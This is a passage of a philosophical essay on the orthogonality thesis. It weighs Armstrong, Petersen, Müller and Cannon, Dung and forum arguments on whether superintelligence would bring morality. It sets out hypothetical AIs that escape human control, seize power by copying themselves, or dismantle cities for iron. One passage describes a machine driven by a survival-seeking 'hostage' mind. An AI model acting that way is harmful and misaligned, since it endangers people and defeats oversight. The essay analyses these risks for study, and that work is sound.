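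Armstrong cites an actual opponent, A. Kornai, who in 2013 used Gewirth's argument as a starting point for research on the morality of AI. Gewirth held that all agents must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, or else contradict themselves. Armstrong asks whether people could build an intelligent machine that doesn't respect those rights. He doesn't discuss Gewirth's reasoning.

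Armstrong first concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent can't remain highly intelligent while successfully pursuing the goal of being much less efficient, and it can't function well if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complicated and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

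Armstrong begins with agents that can exist only in theory. One is AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that chooses actions to maximise the reward signal it receives. It does this roughly as well as any agent could and works with any reward signal, but no real computer could run it. A reader of the draft pointed out that AIXI can care only about the signal it receives, so it can't simply be set to maximise paperclips in the outside world. Armstrong thanked the reader for the correction, and the published version refers to reward signals where the draft referred to utility functions.

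Armstrong then imagines giving something like AIXI the task of designing a smaller machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the designer could succeed, such a machine is possible, even though its designer is not.

Someone who rejects the thesis must say that all such attempts would fail for some goal. A human society with huge resources and a million years could not build an efficient machine with that goal. No training could produce one, and neither could evolution on any planet. The society could not even pursue the goal itself, however strong its motive. Armstrong finds this last consequence especially hard to believe, given what we know about people.

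His list works well against anyone who thinks that wicked or pointless projects must be inefficient, since history contains many efficient ones. It has less force against a realist who thinks the problem is an agent with a bad *final* goal. In a footnote, Armstrong suggests that a society's motive might be a threat from some powerful being, but if people make paperclips to save their lives, making paperclips is not their final goal.

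Armstrong answers this in the part of his paper about machines with human-level abilities. If someone holds a gun to your head, you may put all your intelligence into walking dogs or filling in forms without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong proposes a machine that contains both the threat and the mind under threat. One simple part of the program counts paperclips and erases the rest of the program if the number is too low. The rest is as clever as a human being and wants above all to survive, so the machine as a whole will work very hard to make paperclips.

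A critic may rightly object that this machine contains a hostage that does not itself want paperclips. The hostage might even listen to a moral argument and wish it could act on it. But Armstrong is asking what machines could be made to do, and the hostage would be as dangerous to the city's inhabitants as a machine that did want paperclips. He adds that a humanlike hostage might soon adopt the gunman's goal as its own.

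Armstrong's other methods are more direct. People have wanted a very wide range of things, and he thinks we could give an AI any goal that a person has ever had. We could then reward it for taking that goal further, or try to replace one part of the goal. His example is a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries but has no wish to meet the people she saves. If her mind were a program, we might be able to replace "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips" without making her less dedicated. He admits that this is more speculative.

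Some readers doubt that intelligent beings have goals in the required sense. A commenter on *Superintelligence 9* pointed out that humans, the only general intelligences we know, have habits and conflicting tendencies instead of one fixed aim. The commenter thought we should check that a general intelligence can have a goal before claiming that it can have any goal. Armstrong uses an informal test that doesn't depend on how a mind works internally. If an agent ends up making ice cream wherever it starts, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. Most people would pass this test for a few things, such as finding food.

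Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman machines, because the process of building one might push it towards particular goals. He uses *convergence* for the view that every superintelligence humans designed would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that designers want their machines to share their goals, so they would do everything they could to prevent this, as would a self-improving machine. Convergence is true only if they all fail, even if they see it coming. He also cites an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

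His most interesting argument is about *Oracles*, superintelligent machines that only answer questions, and do so accurately. Suppose we connect an Oracle to an ordinary AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI lists its possible actions, queries the Oracle about the results of each, and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they make up a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. So if no such maximiser is possible, no Oracle is possible either.

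A believer in convergence may accept this conclusion and hold that a superintelligent Oracle would work out what its answers were for and refuse to give them. Armstrong finds this implausible because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, and it would be strange if nobody could use this ability for other purposes. His reply is persuasive if prediction is a separable skill, as it seems to be for a weather forecaster who will tell anyone whether it will rain, but less so if the best predictors must also be agents who decide what to do with their predictions.

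Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved his thesis for machines that people could build. For these he argues only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on an agent's possible final goals. He also expects the first advanced AIs to have a narrow range of goals, because particular teams will build them for particular purposes. For those teams, the thesis is mainly a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to produce good goals and have to put them in deliberately.

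### How both claims can be true

If Armstrong is right, some possible minds are highly intelligent and ignore morality. This doesn't refute the restricted claim, and writing out both claims shows why. Let I(m) mean that the mind m is highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, and R(m) that it is fully rational. Take a sound moral argument against dismantling cities for their iron, and let P(m) mean that this argument would move m strongly enough to stop m from dismantling them.

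- Orthogonality thesis (the part that matters here): ∃m (I(m) ∧ ¬P(m)). At least one possible mind is highly intelligent and would not stop.
- Restricted claim: ∀m (R(m) → P(m)). Every possible mind that is fully rational would stop.

Together, the two claims imply that at least one possible mind is highly intelligent but not fully rational, as Bostrom suggested. The table lists five types of agent and shows how someone who accepts both claims would describe the first four.

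| Agent | Highly intelligent | Fully rational | Moved by the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence that responds to every moral reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary paperclip maximiser | Yes | No | No |
| Kind man who plans badly | No | No | Yes |
| Clumsy robot that wants only paperclips | No | No | No |
| Fully rational paperclip maximiser | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose that only the first four agents were possible. Among them, a concern for people and a concern for paperclips each occur with both high and low intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis requires. The restricted claim is also true, because the only fully rational agent is the first, and the argument persuades it. The kind man isn't fully rational, because full rationality includes instrumental rationality and he keeps missing his train. We could add a clever agent and a stupid agent for every other goal, and both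 claims would still be true as long as the agents with immoral goals were not fully rational, so the two claims are consistent.

The fifth agent, if it is possible, would refute the restricted claim. Hume and Street would presumably say that it is possible, and Korsgaard and Parfit that it isn't. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support either side, because it requires only a maximiser that is good at making paperclips, and the second agent meets that requirement.

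To make the two claims conflict, we have to add a link between intelligence and full rationality:

∀m (I(m) → R(m))

Refuting the orthogonality thesis this way requires every possible highly intelligent mind to be fully rational. The ordinary maximiser, being highly intelligent, would then have to be fully rational, so the moral argument would have to move it. A maximiser that the argument leaves unmoved could not exist, and the thesis would be false. If intelligence only usually brought full rationality, that would be very good news for engineers, but the thesis would survive.

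Even this link would produce no conflict if moral arguments moved rational agents only a little. A fully rational maximiser might then feel a slight reluctance, as Bostrom's first suggestion allows, and dismantle the city anyway. There would also be no conflict if moral arguments merely convinced rational agents, since an agent can be convinced and still do nothing, like Brink's amoralist.

Yudkowsky's article mentions a stronger view, "universalist moral internalism", which needs no extra link because it holds that knowing what is right motivates *any* being that knows it, rational or not. This view contradicts the orthogonality thesis if a superintelligent maximiser would know what is right. One way to defend this view is to deny that the maximiser truly understands what is right, even if it can predict everything that people will say about the subject. Yudkowsky compares this to the "No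 True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation about Scotsmen by declaring that the counterexamples aren't true Scotsmen. But Bostrom had allowed for the same possibility when he mentioned a faculty that an agent might need to fully understand moral facts. Whether the defence is a fallacy depends on whether the realist can describe such an understanding without using the agent's indifference as the only evidence that it is missing.

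The restricted claim therefore can't support the hope, which Yudkowsky held in 1996, that a superintelligent AI would find morality unaided. That hope depends on a link between intelligence and full rationality. A reader of Armstrong's draft proposed one way the link might hold. Perhaps an AI can't improve itself beyond a certain point without "philosophical ability", meaning roughly the ability to solve confusing problems that nobody can easily formalise. That ability might reliably lead any agent that has it to the same final goal.

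Armstrong replied that he wanted to show only that this was very unlikely, not impossible. He asked why philosophical ability should have such an effect when nobody would expect it of mathematical ability. The reader answered that questions about how to make decisions and what to value are both about what one ought to do, so a talent for the first might bring a talent for the second. The reader added that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and that an ultimate philosopher might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary. Another participant objected that an agent with a definite goal has no use for this dislike, since giving up the goal because it is arbitrary would not help the agent achieve it. The first reader accepted much of this but replied that humans don't have such goals, and that evolution might nearly always produce minds like ours, which can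 acquire real goals only by doing philosophy.

This disagreement is about how minds develop, and no definition of "intelligence" can settle it. Dung says in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis must hold that moral reasoning and knowledge constrain a system's final goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, look for such a constraint in human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on and revise one's goals.

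## Whether greater intelligence would bring full rationality

Even if intelligence is skill at prediction and planning, full rationality also includes responding to moral reasons, and a possible mind could have the first without the second, we still don't know whether the minds that people build will have both. A violinist could in principle play superbly without being able to read music, but hardly anyone in a symphony orchestra is like that, because the training that develops one skill usually develops the other. The hope that an AI will find morality unaided depends on a similar link between planning well and responding to moral reasons.

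### The 2013 argument that an AI could work out morality

In November 2013 a participant in the discussion of *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* argued for such a link from three premises:

1. A sizeable part of the space of possible minds consists of rational agents whom arguments can persuade.
2. AI researchers are aiming for that part.
3. An agent can work out morality, or somebody can express it as a persuasive argument.

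If all three are true, a successful project will probably produce a machine that learns what morality requires and accepts it, so its builders won't have to build morality into it.

The participant complained that opponents had concentrated on a version of the first premise, the most likely of the three to be true, and had hardly argued against the third, the most contentious. This is fair as far as the grey man is concerned, because he shows that arguments can't persuade some minds, while the first premise is only that they can persuade many. The orthogonality thesis even supports the premise. As someone in the thread pointed out, if more or less any final goal can go with great intelligence, some possible agents are highly intelligent and value being rational for its own sake.

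A more serious objection is nshepperd's agent, which plans perfectly and never changes its goal. The reply was that people don't normally call such an agent rational. They expect a rational person to accept good arguments that don't suit her, and they have names like "monomania" for the efficient pursuit of an arbitrary goal. This protects the first premise from the objection, but the second premise has to use "rational" in the same sense. It is much less obvious that AI researchers are trying to build machines that give up their goals when they hear a good argument against them. A company that wants software to run its warehouse, for example, may prefer software that keeps the goal it was given.

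Other participants pointed out that people can aim at something and still miss. One of them said that the side of a barn might be only one per cent of what a person could shoot at from a hundred paces and still be easy to hit, but a coin on the side of the barn would be hard to hit however carefully she aimed. The reply was that people who try to program human values directly can miss too, with worse results, because an AI that was merely irrational would be about as dangerous as David Icke, a British conspiracy theorist. That may be true of an AI that reasons badly about everything. But if rationality includes being open to moral arguments, an AI could also narrowly miss it by planning brilliantly and ignoring those arguments, as a paperclip maximiser would.

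The defender of the argument was right that researchers don't pick minds at random, so even if 99 per cent of possible minds don't care about people, the chance of building one of them need not be 99 per cent. Both sides tend to forget this.

Another participant objected to the third premise with Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters, fictional beings who care about sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. The example was meant to suggest that minds don't tend to arrive at what we call morality unless they developed much as we did. Because it is fictional, it illustrates this possibility but is not evidence for it. Someone replied that agents will need morality, in a broad sense, if they live in a society, can hurt or please each other, and have to share limited resources.

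According to a further reply, this left out the condition that the agents be about as weak as ordinary citizens. People of different religions have learned to live together partly because none of them has enough power to make himself king. An AI might get that power by earning money, buying computers and running copies of itself, each of which could earn more. An agent that developed in a society where it was far stronger than everyone else might instead acquire a "conqueror morality", a morality of how much it could take from the others without using them up.

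One suggestion was to raise AIs in simulated societies and take them only from those that had not descended into mass slaughter. A critic replied that this replaces the problem of making one AI that won't kill you with that of making a whole society of them. The method also seems to select for the wrong thing, since a machine from a peaceful simulation would have learned to get along with equals who could punish it, and people may not be its equals.

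A society can teach its members to cooperate whether or not there are any moral truths. The third premise could also be true if there are moral truths that a machine can discover by thinking, even when they are of no use to it.

### Does moral realism supply the link?

In a follow-up post on 5 November 2013, Hallquist wrote that he found it hard to see why anyone would think the orthogonality thesis conflicts with moral realism. His reasons came partly from the philosophy of religion. Stephen Law had challenged theists to explain why belief in a good God is more reasonable than belief in an equally powerful evil one. Theists would have an easy answer if moral realism implied that a sufficiently intelligent being must be good, but Hallquist observed that they mostly don't try to argue this. Philosophers before Kant did argue it, and he suspected that they got away with weak premises because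 it was dangerous to question proofs of God's existence. He also thought that a being could know everything else and still be blind about morality.

If most theists neglect an argument, that is only weak evidence against it. One of Hallquist's readers gave a more useful answer by listing what it would take for moral realism to conflict with the orthogonality thesis. Moral realism alone implies nothing about what intelligent beings want. A conflict also requires that moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent would grasp at least some moral truths. Even these additions may not be enough, because the agent might grasp that lying is wrong but not that dismantling cities is wrong, or its desire for iron might outweigh its moral motivation.

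*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a later forum post, argues from intelligence to true moral beliefs, and from those beliefs to limits on final goals, in steps that resemble the ones Danaher set out in 2012. But it concludes that superintelligent agents are very likely, rather than certain, to be moral, and its target is Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on goals. A strong tendency towards morality would be awkward for Armstrong even if a few immoral superintelligences remained possible, because he warned builders not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

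As in Danaher's version, the doubtful step is from true beliefs in general to true moral beliefs. If clever people tend to have better moral beliefs, that would be some evidence for this step. But nearly all humans start out caring about somebody, so we couldn't safely extend that evidence to machines that don't.

Surveys show how many philosophers accept two of the three assumptions that Hallquist's reader listed. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26 per cent anti-realism. In the 2009 survey the figures were 56 and 28 per cent. On moral motivation, roughly 40 per cent of the 2020 respondents favoured internalism and about as many favoured externalism.

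This is a good reason not to treat moral realism as eccentric, but we can learn little from it about superintelligence. If 62 per cent are realists and 40 per cent are internalists, the share who are both could be anything from 2 to 40 per cent. The question about motivation doesn't separate philosophers who think moral judgements motivate everybody from those who think they motivate only rational people. Neither question covers whether a machine that got better at planning would come to know what is right, so a philosopher could answer "realism" and "internalism" and still expect a paperclip maximiser never to make a moral judgement.

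### Machines that must think about their goals

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, tried to get from intelligence to ethics without assuming that a superintelligence would simply notice the moral truth. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, agreed that Bostrom's account of how superintelligent machines might wipe us out is worth taking very seriously, but argued that things might turn out better than Bostrom feared. His argument is roughly this:

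1. Goals that are good for people are too abstract for anyone to program in advance with confidence, so a superintelligence with such complex goals would have to learn them.
2. A machine that has to learn its final goals must in effect reason about what those goals are.
3. It will be especially clear to a superintelligence that there are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's.
4. A superintelligence's reasoning about its own goals could therefore turn out to be ethical reasoning.

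The word "could" is important here. *Dr. Steve Petersen Offers Outlook on Coexistence of Humans & Robots*, a Niagara University news item about the published chapter, likewise describes it as concluding that a superintelligence "would (or could)" learn to be ethical.

Suppose the owners of a hotel tell a machine to look after the guests well. They can't list everything this involves, so the machine has to learn it. When a drunken guest asks for his car keys, the machine must decide whether handing them over counts as looking after him. Petersen's first two premises fit this case well. But the machine may decide by working out what the owners meant, or which answer will earn their approval. Petersen needs it to ask what is worth wanting, and it can learn a complex goal without asking that, just as a tax lawyer can work out what a complicated law requires without asking whether the law is just.

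His argument also doesn't apply to a machine with a simple goal. If good goals are hard to program, hurried builders might choose an easier goal, such as maximizing the number of paperclips.

The third premise is doubtful too. Noon is different from midnight even though there is no sharp line between day and night. Similarly, my goals may shade into those of my family and colleagues, with whom I have made plans, and remain quite separate from a stranger's. *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis*, a forum essay, makes a more radical claim about boundaries. It argues that a superintelligence would discover either that we are all one subject or that nobody has a lasting self, and that this undermines the idea that superintelligent agents could diverge in their values. Such a discovery might trouble an egoist, who has a special concern for himself. The maximiser has no such concern, so it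 would still want the iron even if it learned that it and the city's inhabitants were a single subject.

Müller and Cannon criticise the usual argument that AI might destroy humanity, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI could become superintelligent and escape our control. They think the claim about control requires general intelligence, which in their view includes the ability to revise one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. If so, "intelligence" has a different meaning in each premise, and the argument is invalid. If it has the same meaning in both, they think at least one premise is false. They still allow that a merely instrumental AI could do a great deal of damage.

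Their opponents can reply that a machine needs only enough skill to escape our control. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1*, a version of Armstrong's paper, lets readers replace "artificial intelligence" with "efficient agent". Its concern is whether a system can achieve its goals in varied situations, whatever goes on inside it. A machine that plans better than we do in trade, engineering and war could take over without evaluating whether its goal was good.

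Müller and Cannon could answer that so capable a machine would be able to question its own goals. If it can study people's goals and motives, it should be able to study its own. This is plausible, but being able to review a goal doesn't determine what the review will conclude. When a maximiser considers whether to go on making paperclips, it needs some standard for deciding. If nothing but paperclips matters to it, it will keep the goal it has. Reflection will change its goal only if it already cares about something else, or if reasons can move it regardless of what it cares about. The second possibility is the realist claim again, which Müller and Cannon's distinction doesn't show to be true.

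*The Superwisdom Thesis* argues that recognising objective value is part of intelligence, because intelligent systems judge as well as calculate, telling better from worse and elegant from crude. The maximiser does judge in this way, since it can tell a good furnace from a bad one. But a furnace is good or bad for a purpose, and being an excellent judge of furnaces doesn't make anyone more likely to see value in the people who live next to one.

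Dung examined two arguments that a superintelligence must have morally acceptable goals. According to the first, intelligence and the ability to reason about morality depend on each other. Dung replied that this argument misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. A barrister may need to understand mercy very well to win over a jury, yet care only about her fee. Similarly, a superintelligence might need moral reasoning to deal with people, even if it had no moral goal.

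The second argument relies on moral realism and internalism, and Dung thought that it is mistaken about what internalism implies. Internalism concerns only those who make moral judgements, and doesn't imply that every intelligent being makes them. If the maximiser calls things wrong only in inverted commas, it has made no judgement of the kind internalism is about. So internalism can't guarantee that the machine is moral. The optimist must show separately that a very intelligent machine would make real moral judgements and would get them right.

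### Mathematical truths and moral truths

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay posted on several forums, argues for this missing step. To take over the world, a machine would have to know calculus, and it would surely realise that there can't be married bachelors. It can't see or touch what makes such things true, so it must be able to discover them by reasoning. The author expects that it would discover moral truths in the same way. Natural selection shaped human beings to have children, but it also gave them a general ability to reason, which they have used to realise that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational.

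The author argues that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser isn't enough to show that a superintelligence would be like that. We can also imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, and a few creationists are very clever, but we should still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. The author gives the orthogonality thesis only about a 50 per cent chance of being true.

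A reader who accepted moral realism gave what seems to be the best reply. A false belief about married bachelors eventually leads to a contradiction, so a mind can find the mistake by making its beliefs consistent. A false moral view doesn't seem to lead to one. The reader compared all possible beliefs to a giant spider's web with many dense clusters, each a perfectly coherent set of beliefs. Reasoning carries a mind along the threads to a cluster near where it started. Nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the others, so a mind that starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it, however well it reasons. On this view, humans are on the right track about morality because of their starting points rather than their intelligence. A realist who accepts this has a reason to believe the orthogonality thesis.

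The essay answers that reasoning can do more than make our beliefs fit together. Someone who at first sees nothing wrong with the hedonist's indifference to future Tuesdays may come to see, after more thought, that it is irrational. This does happen, but it could be explained in two ways. These people may have grasped a truth that any good reasoner would grasp, or they may have noticed what follows from their own dislike of pain.

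Mathematics doesn't settle which explanation is right. Euclid's geometry is consistent, and so are geometries in which parallel lines meet. Mathematicians study them all, and physicists found out by measurement which kind describes the space around us. Nobody knows how to make a comparable measurement for ethics. A realist may point out that mathematicians also accept some axioms about infinite sets that no measurement supports. But a participant in the 2013 discussion thought that such axioms just seem true to humans, and that an alien race might find them "just plain weird". If that is right, a machine that shared our calculus might not share all our mathematics.

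The essay also cites GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 can discuss morality as coherently as it discusses other subjects, and the author takes this as some reason to think that a general reasoner would have no special difficulty with morality. GPT-4 learned about morality from human writing, as it learned about etiquette. Its ability to discuss morality is therefore good evidence that a machine can learn what people think about it, but doesn't show that a machine would have found this out alone or would care about it.

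Another forum writer argued that a machine would have to learn morality to understand people. The argument assumes that moral truths motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, which Bostrom had allowed for the sake of argument. If human behaviour depends on those truths, nobody can predict it accurately without comprehending them. A machine planning something we would fight to prevent would have to predict our behaviour. A superintelligence that planned to turn us into paperclips would therefore learn what is right while preparing, and this knowledge would compel it to change its plans.

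If this argument worked, it would rule out exactly the combinations of intelligence and goals that people worry about. But the writer admitted that a machine wouldn't need to predict us if its project was too small for anyone to notice, if we would find out too late, or if the machine was so powerful that nothing we did could make a difference.

The bigger problem is that people act on what they *believe* to be right. To predict how a planter in 1800 would respond to a revolt, we would need to know that he thought he was entitled to own slaves. Knowing that he was wrong would not improve the forecast. Bostrom thought that comprehending moral truths might require a certain faculty, but a machine without it could still learn what every person on earth believes about right and wrong.

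A more modest suggestion is that intelligence affects how a machine pursues its goal and not what the goal is. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be done from facts alone, but considers it a strong argument only about final goals and a weak one about the process of pursuing them. We can easily imagine cases that support this. A maximiser that has to buy ore from the same suppliers for 30 years may find that it gets more ore by keeping every promise than by working out each time whether to break one. But this morality depends on needing other people, and the maximiser would have no reason to keep to it once it could mine the ore itself.

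### Would competition remove pointless goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published on LessWrong in April 2026, concedes much more to Yudkowsky than the defender of the 2013 argument did. It accepts that no argument works on every mind, that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. But it expresses doubt that a machine which kept reflecting on itself and improving itself would keep such a crude goal, and draws on the philosopher Nick Land to argue that competition would favour machines that want intelligence for its own sake.

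The argument is that continuing to want paperclips puts a machine at a disadvantage. "Paperclip" is a human word for a piece of bent wire, and the machine has to keep working out what the word refers to as its understanding of physics changes. It must also turn down improvements to its design that would change its motives. Meanwhile, it has to compete with machines that want only to become more capable and don't need to do this translation. The author calls the disadvantage an "alignment tax" and expects the machines without it to win in the end.

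Humans provide some evidence that goals change as minds develop. Natural selection favoured ancestors who explored the next valley, and their descendants have mapped the faint radiation left over from the early universe. People also use birth control, establish monasteries, and worry about animals and dead strangers. The author thinks that general intelligence makes urges such as the one to explore broader and more abstract, and sees no reason why a machine's urges should stay fixed.

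Several readers complained that the essay attacks a view nobody holds, because the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible and everyone knows that competition will produce some goals more often than others. They are right about what Bostrom wrote, but when one reader had asked people what the thesis implies, 14 of the 16 who replied chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. Sixteen people are too few to prove much, though the confusion is familiar. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum post, argues that people defend the thesis as a claim about which minds are possible and then write as if they had shown that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments justify.

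Whether the disadvantage of valuing intelligence only as a means would matter depends on its size. A paperclip maximiser can see that it needs intelligence to win, so it may put off making its first paperclip for a thousand years and devote all its resources to research until then. During that time, it will behave almost exactly like a rival that loves research for its own sake. The author accepts that a machine can value intelligence purely as a means, but thinks the difference would still affect the outcome of a long enough competition. If the disadvantage is small, a good head start may matter more.

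The most serious difficulty, according to the author, is that a machine with a foolish goal, such as making paperclips, might defeat every rival early and then have nobody left to compete with. The author replies that keeping power over everything would demand more and more intelligence, since the machine would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee. That explains why the machine would keep getting more intelligent, but not why it would stop wanting paperclips. Another reader doubts that competition favours intelligence, because ants have done extremely well without much of it, and swarms of simple programs that copied themselves quickly might beat a few brilliant ones. The author answers that ants aren't competing with us for control, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

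Unlike most writers on either side, the author lists observations that would count against this argument. They would be less confident if increasingly capable systems kept the literal goals of their training while their understanding of the world changed, or if agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that seek intelligence in complex environments.

Even if the prediction is correct, it doesn't give the critics what they need, because a machine that has given up paperclips for intelligence still has no concern for the city's inhabitants and will want their iron for computers. The author says that the result may be cold and utterly indifferent to whether we survive. An optimist might argue that reflection widens our concern for others, citing people who worry about animals and dead strangers. But those people began by caring about their families and friends, so they already had some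 concern to widen.

Competition among AI companies may make machines even less likely to respond to moral reasons. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that morality is an adaptation to the biological and social pressures our ancestors faced, and that competition will instead put machines under pressure to be efficient. Any morality the builders included would then be at risk whenever it reduced efficiency. Even if morality is an adaptation, moral realism could still be true, since our eyes are adaptations too and they show us things that are really there. But the argument does suggest that a machine with a different history might never develop the ability to recognize moral reasons, and that a company might remove that ability if it slowed the machine down.
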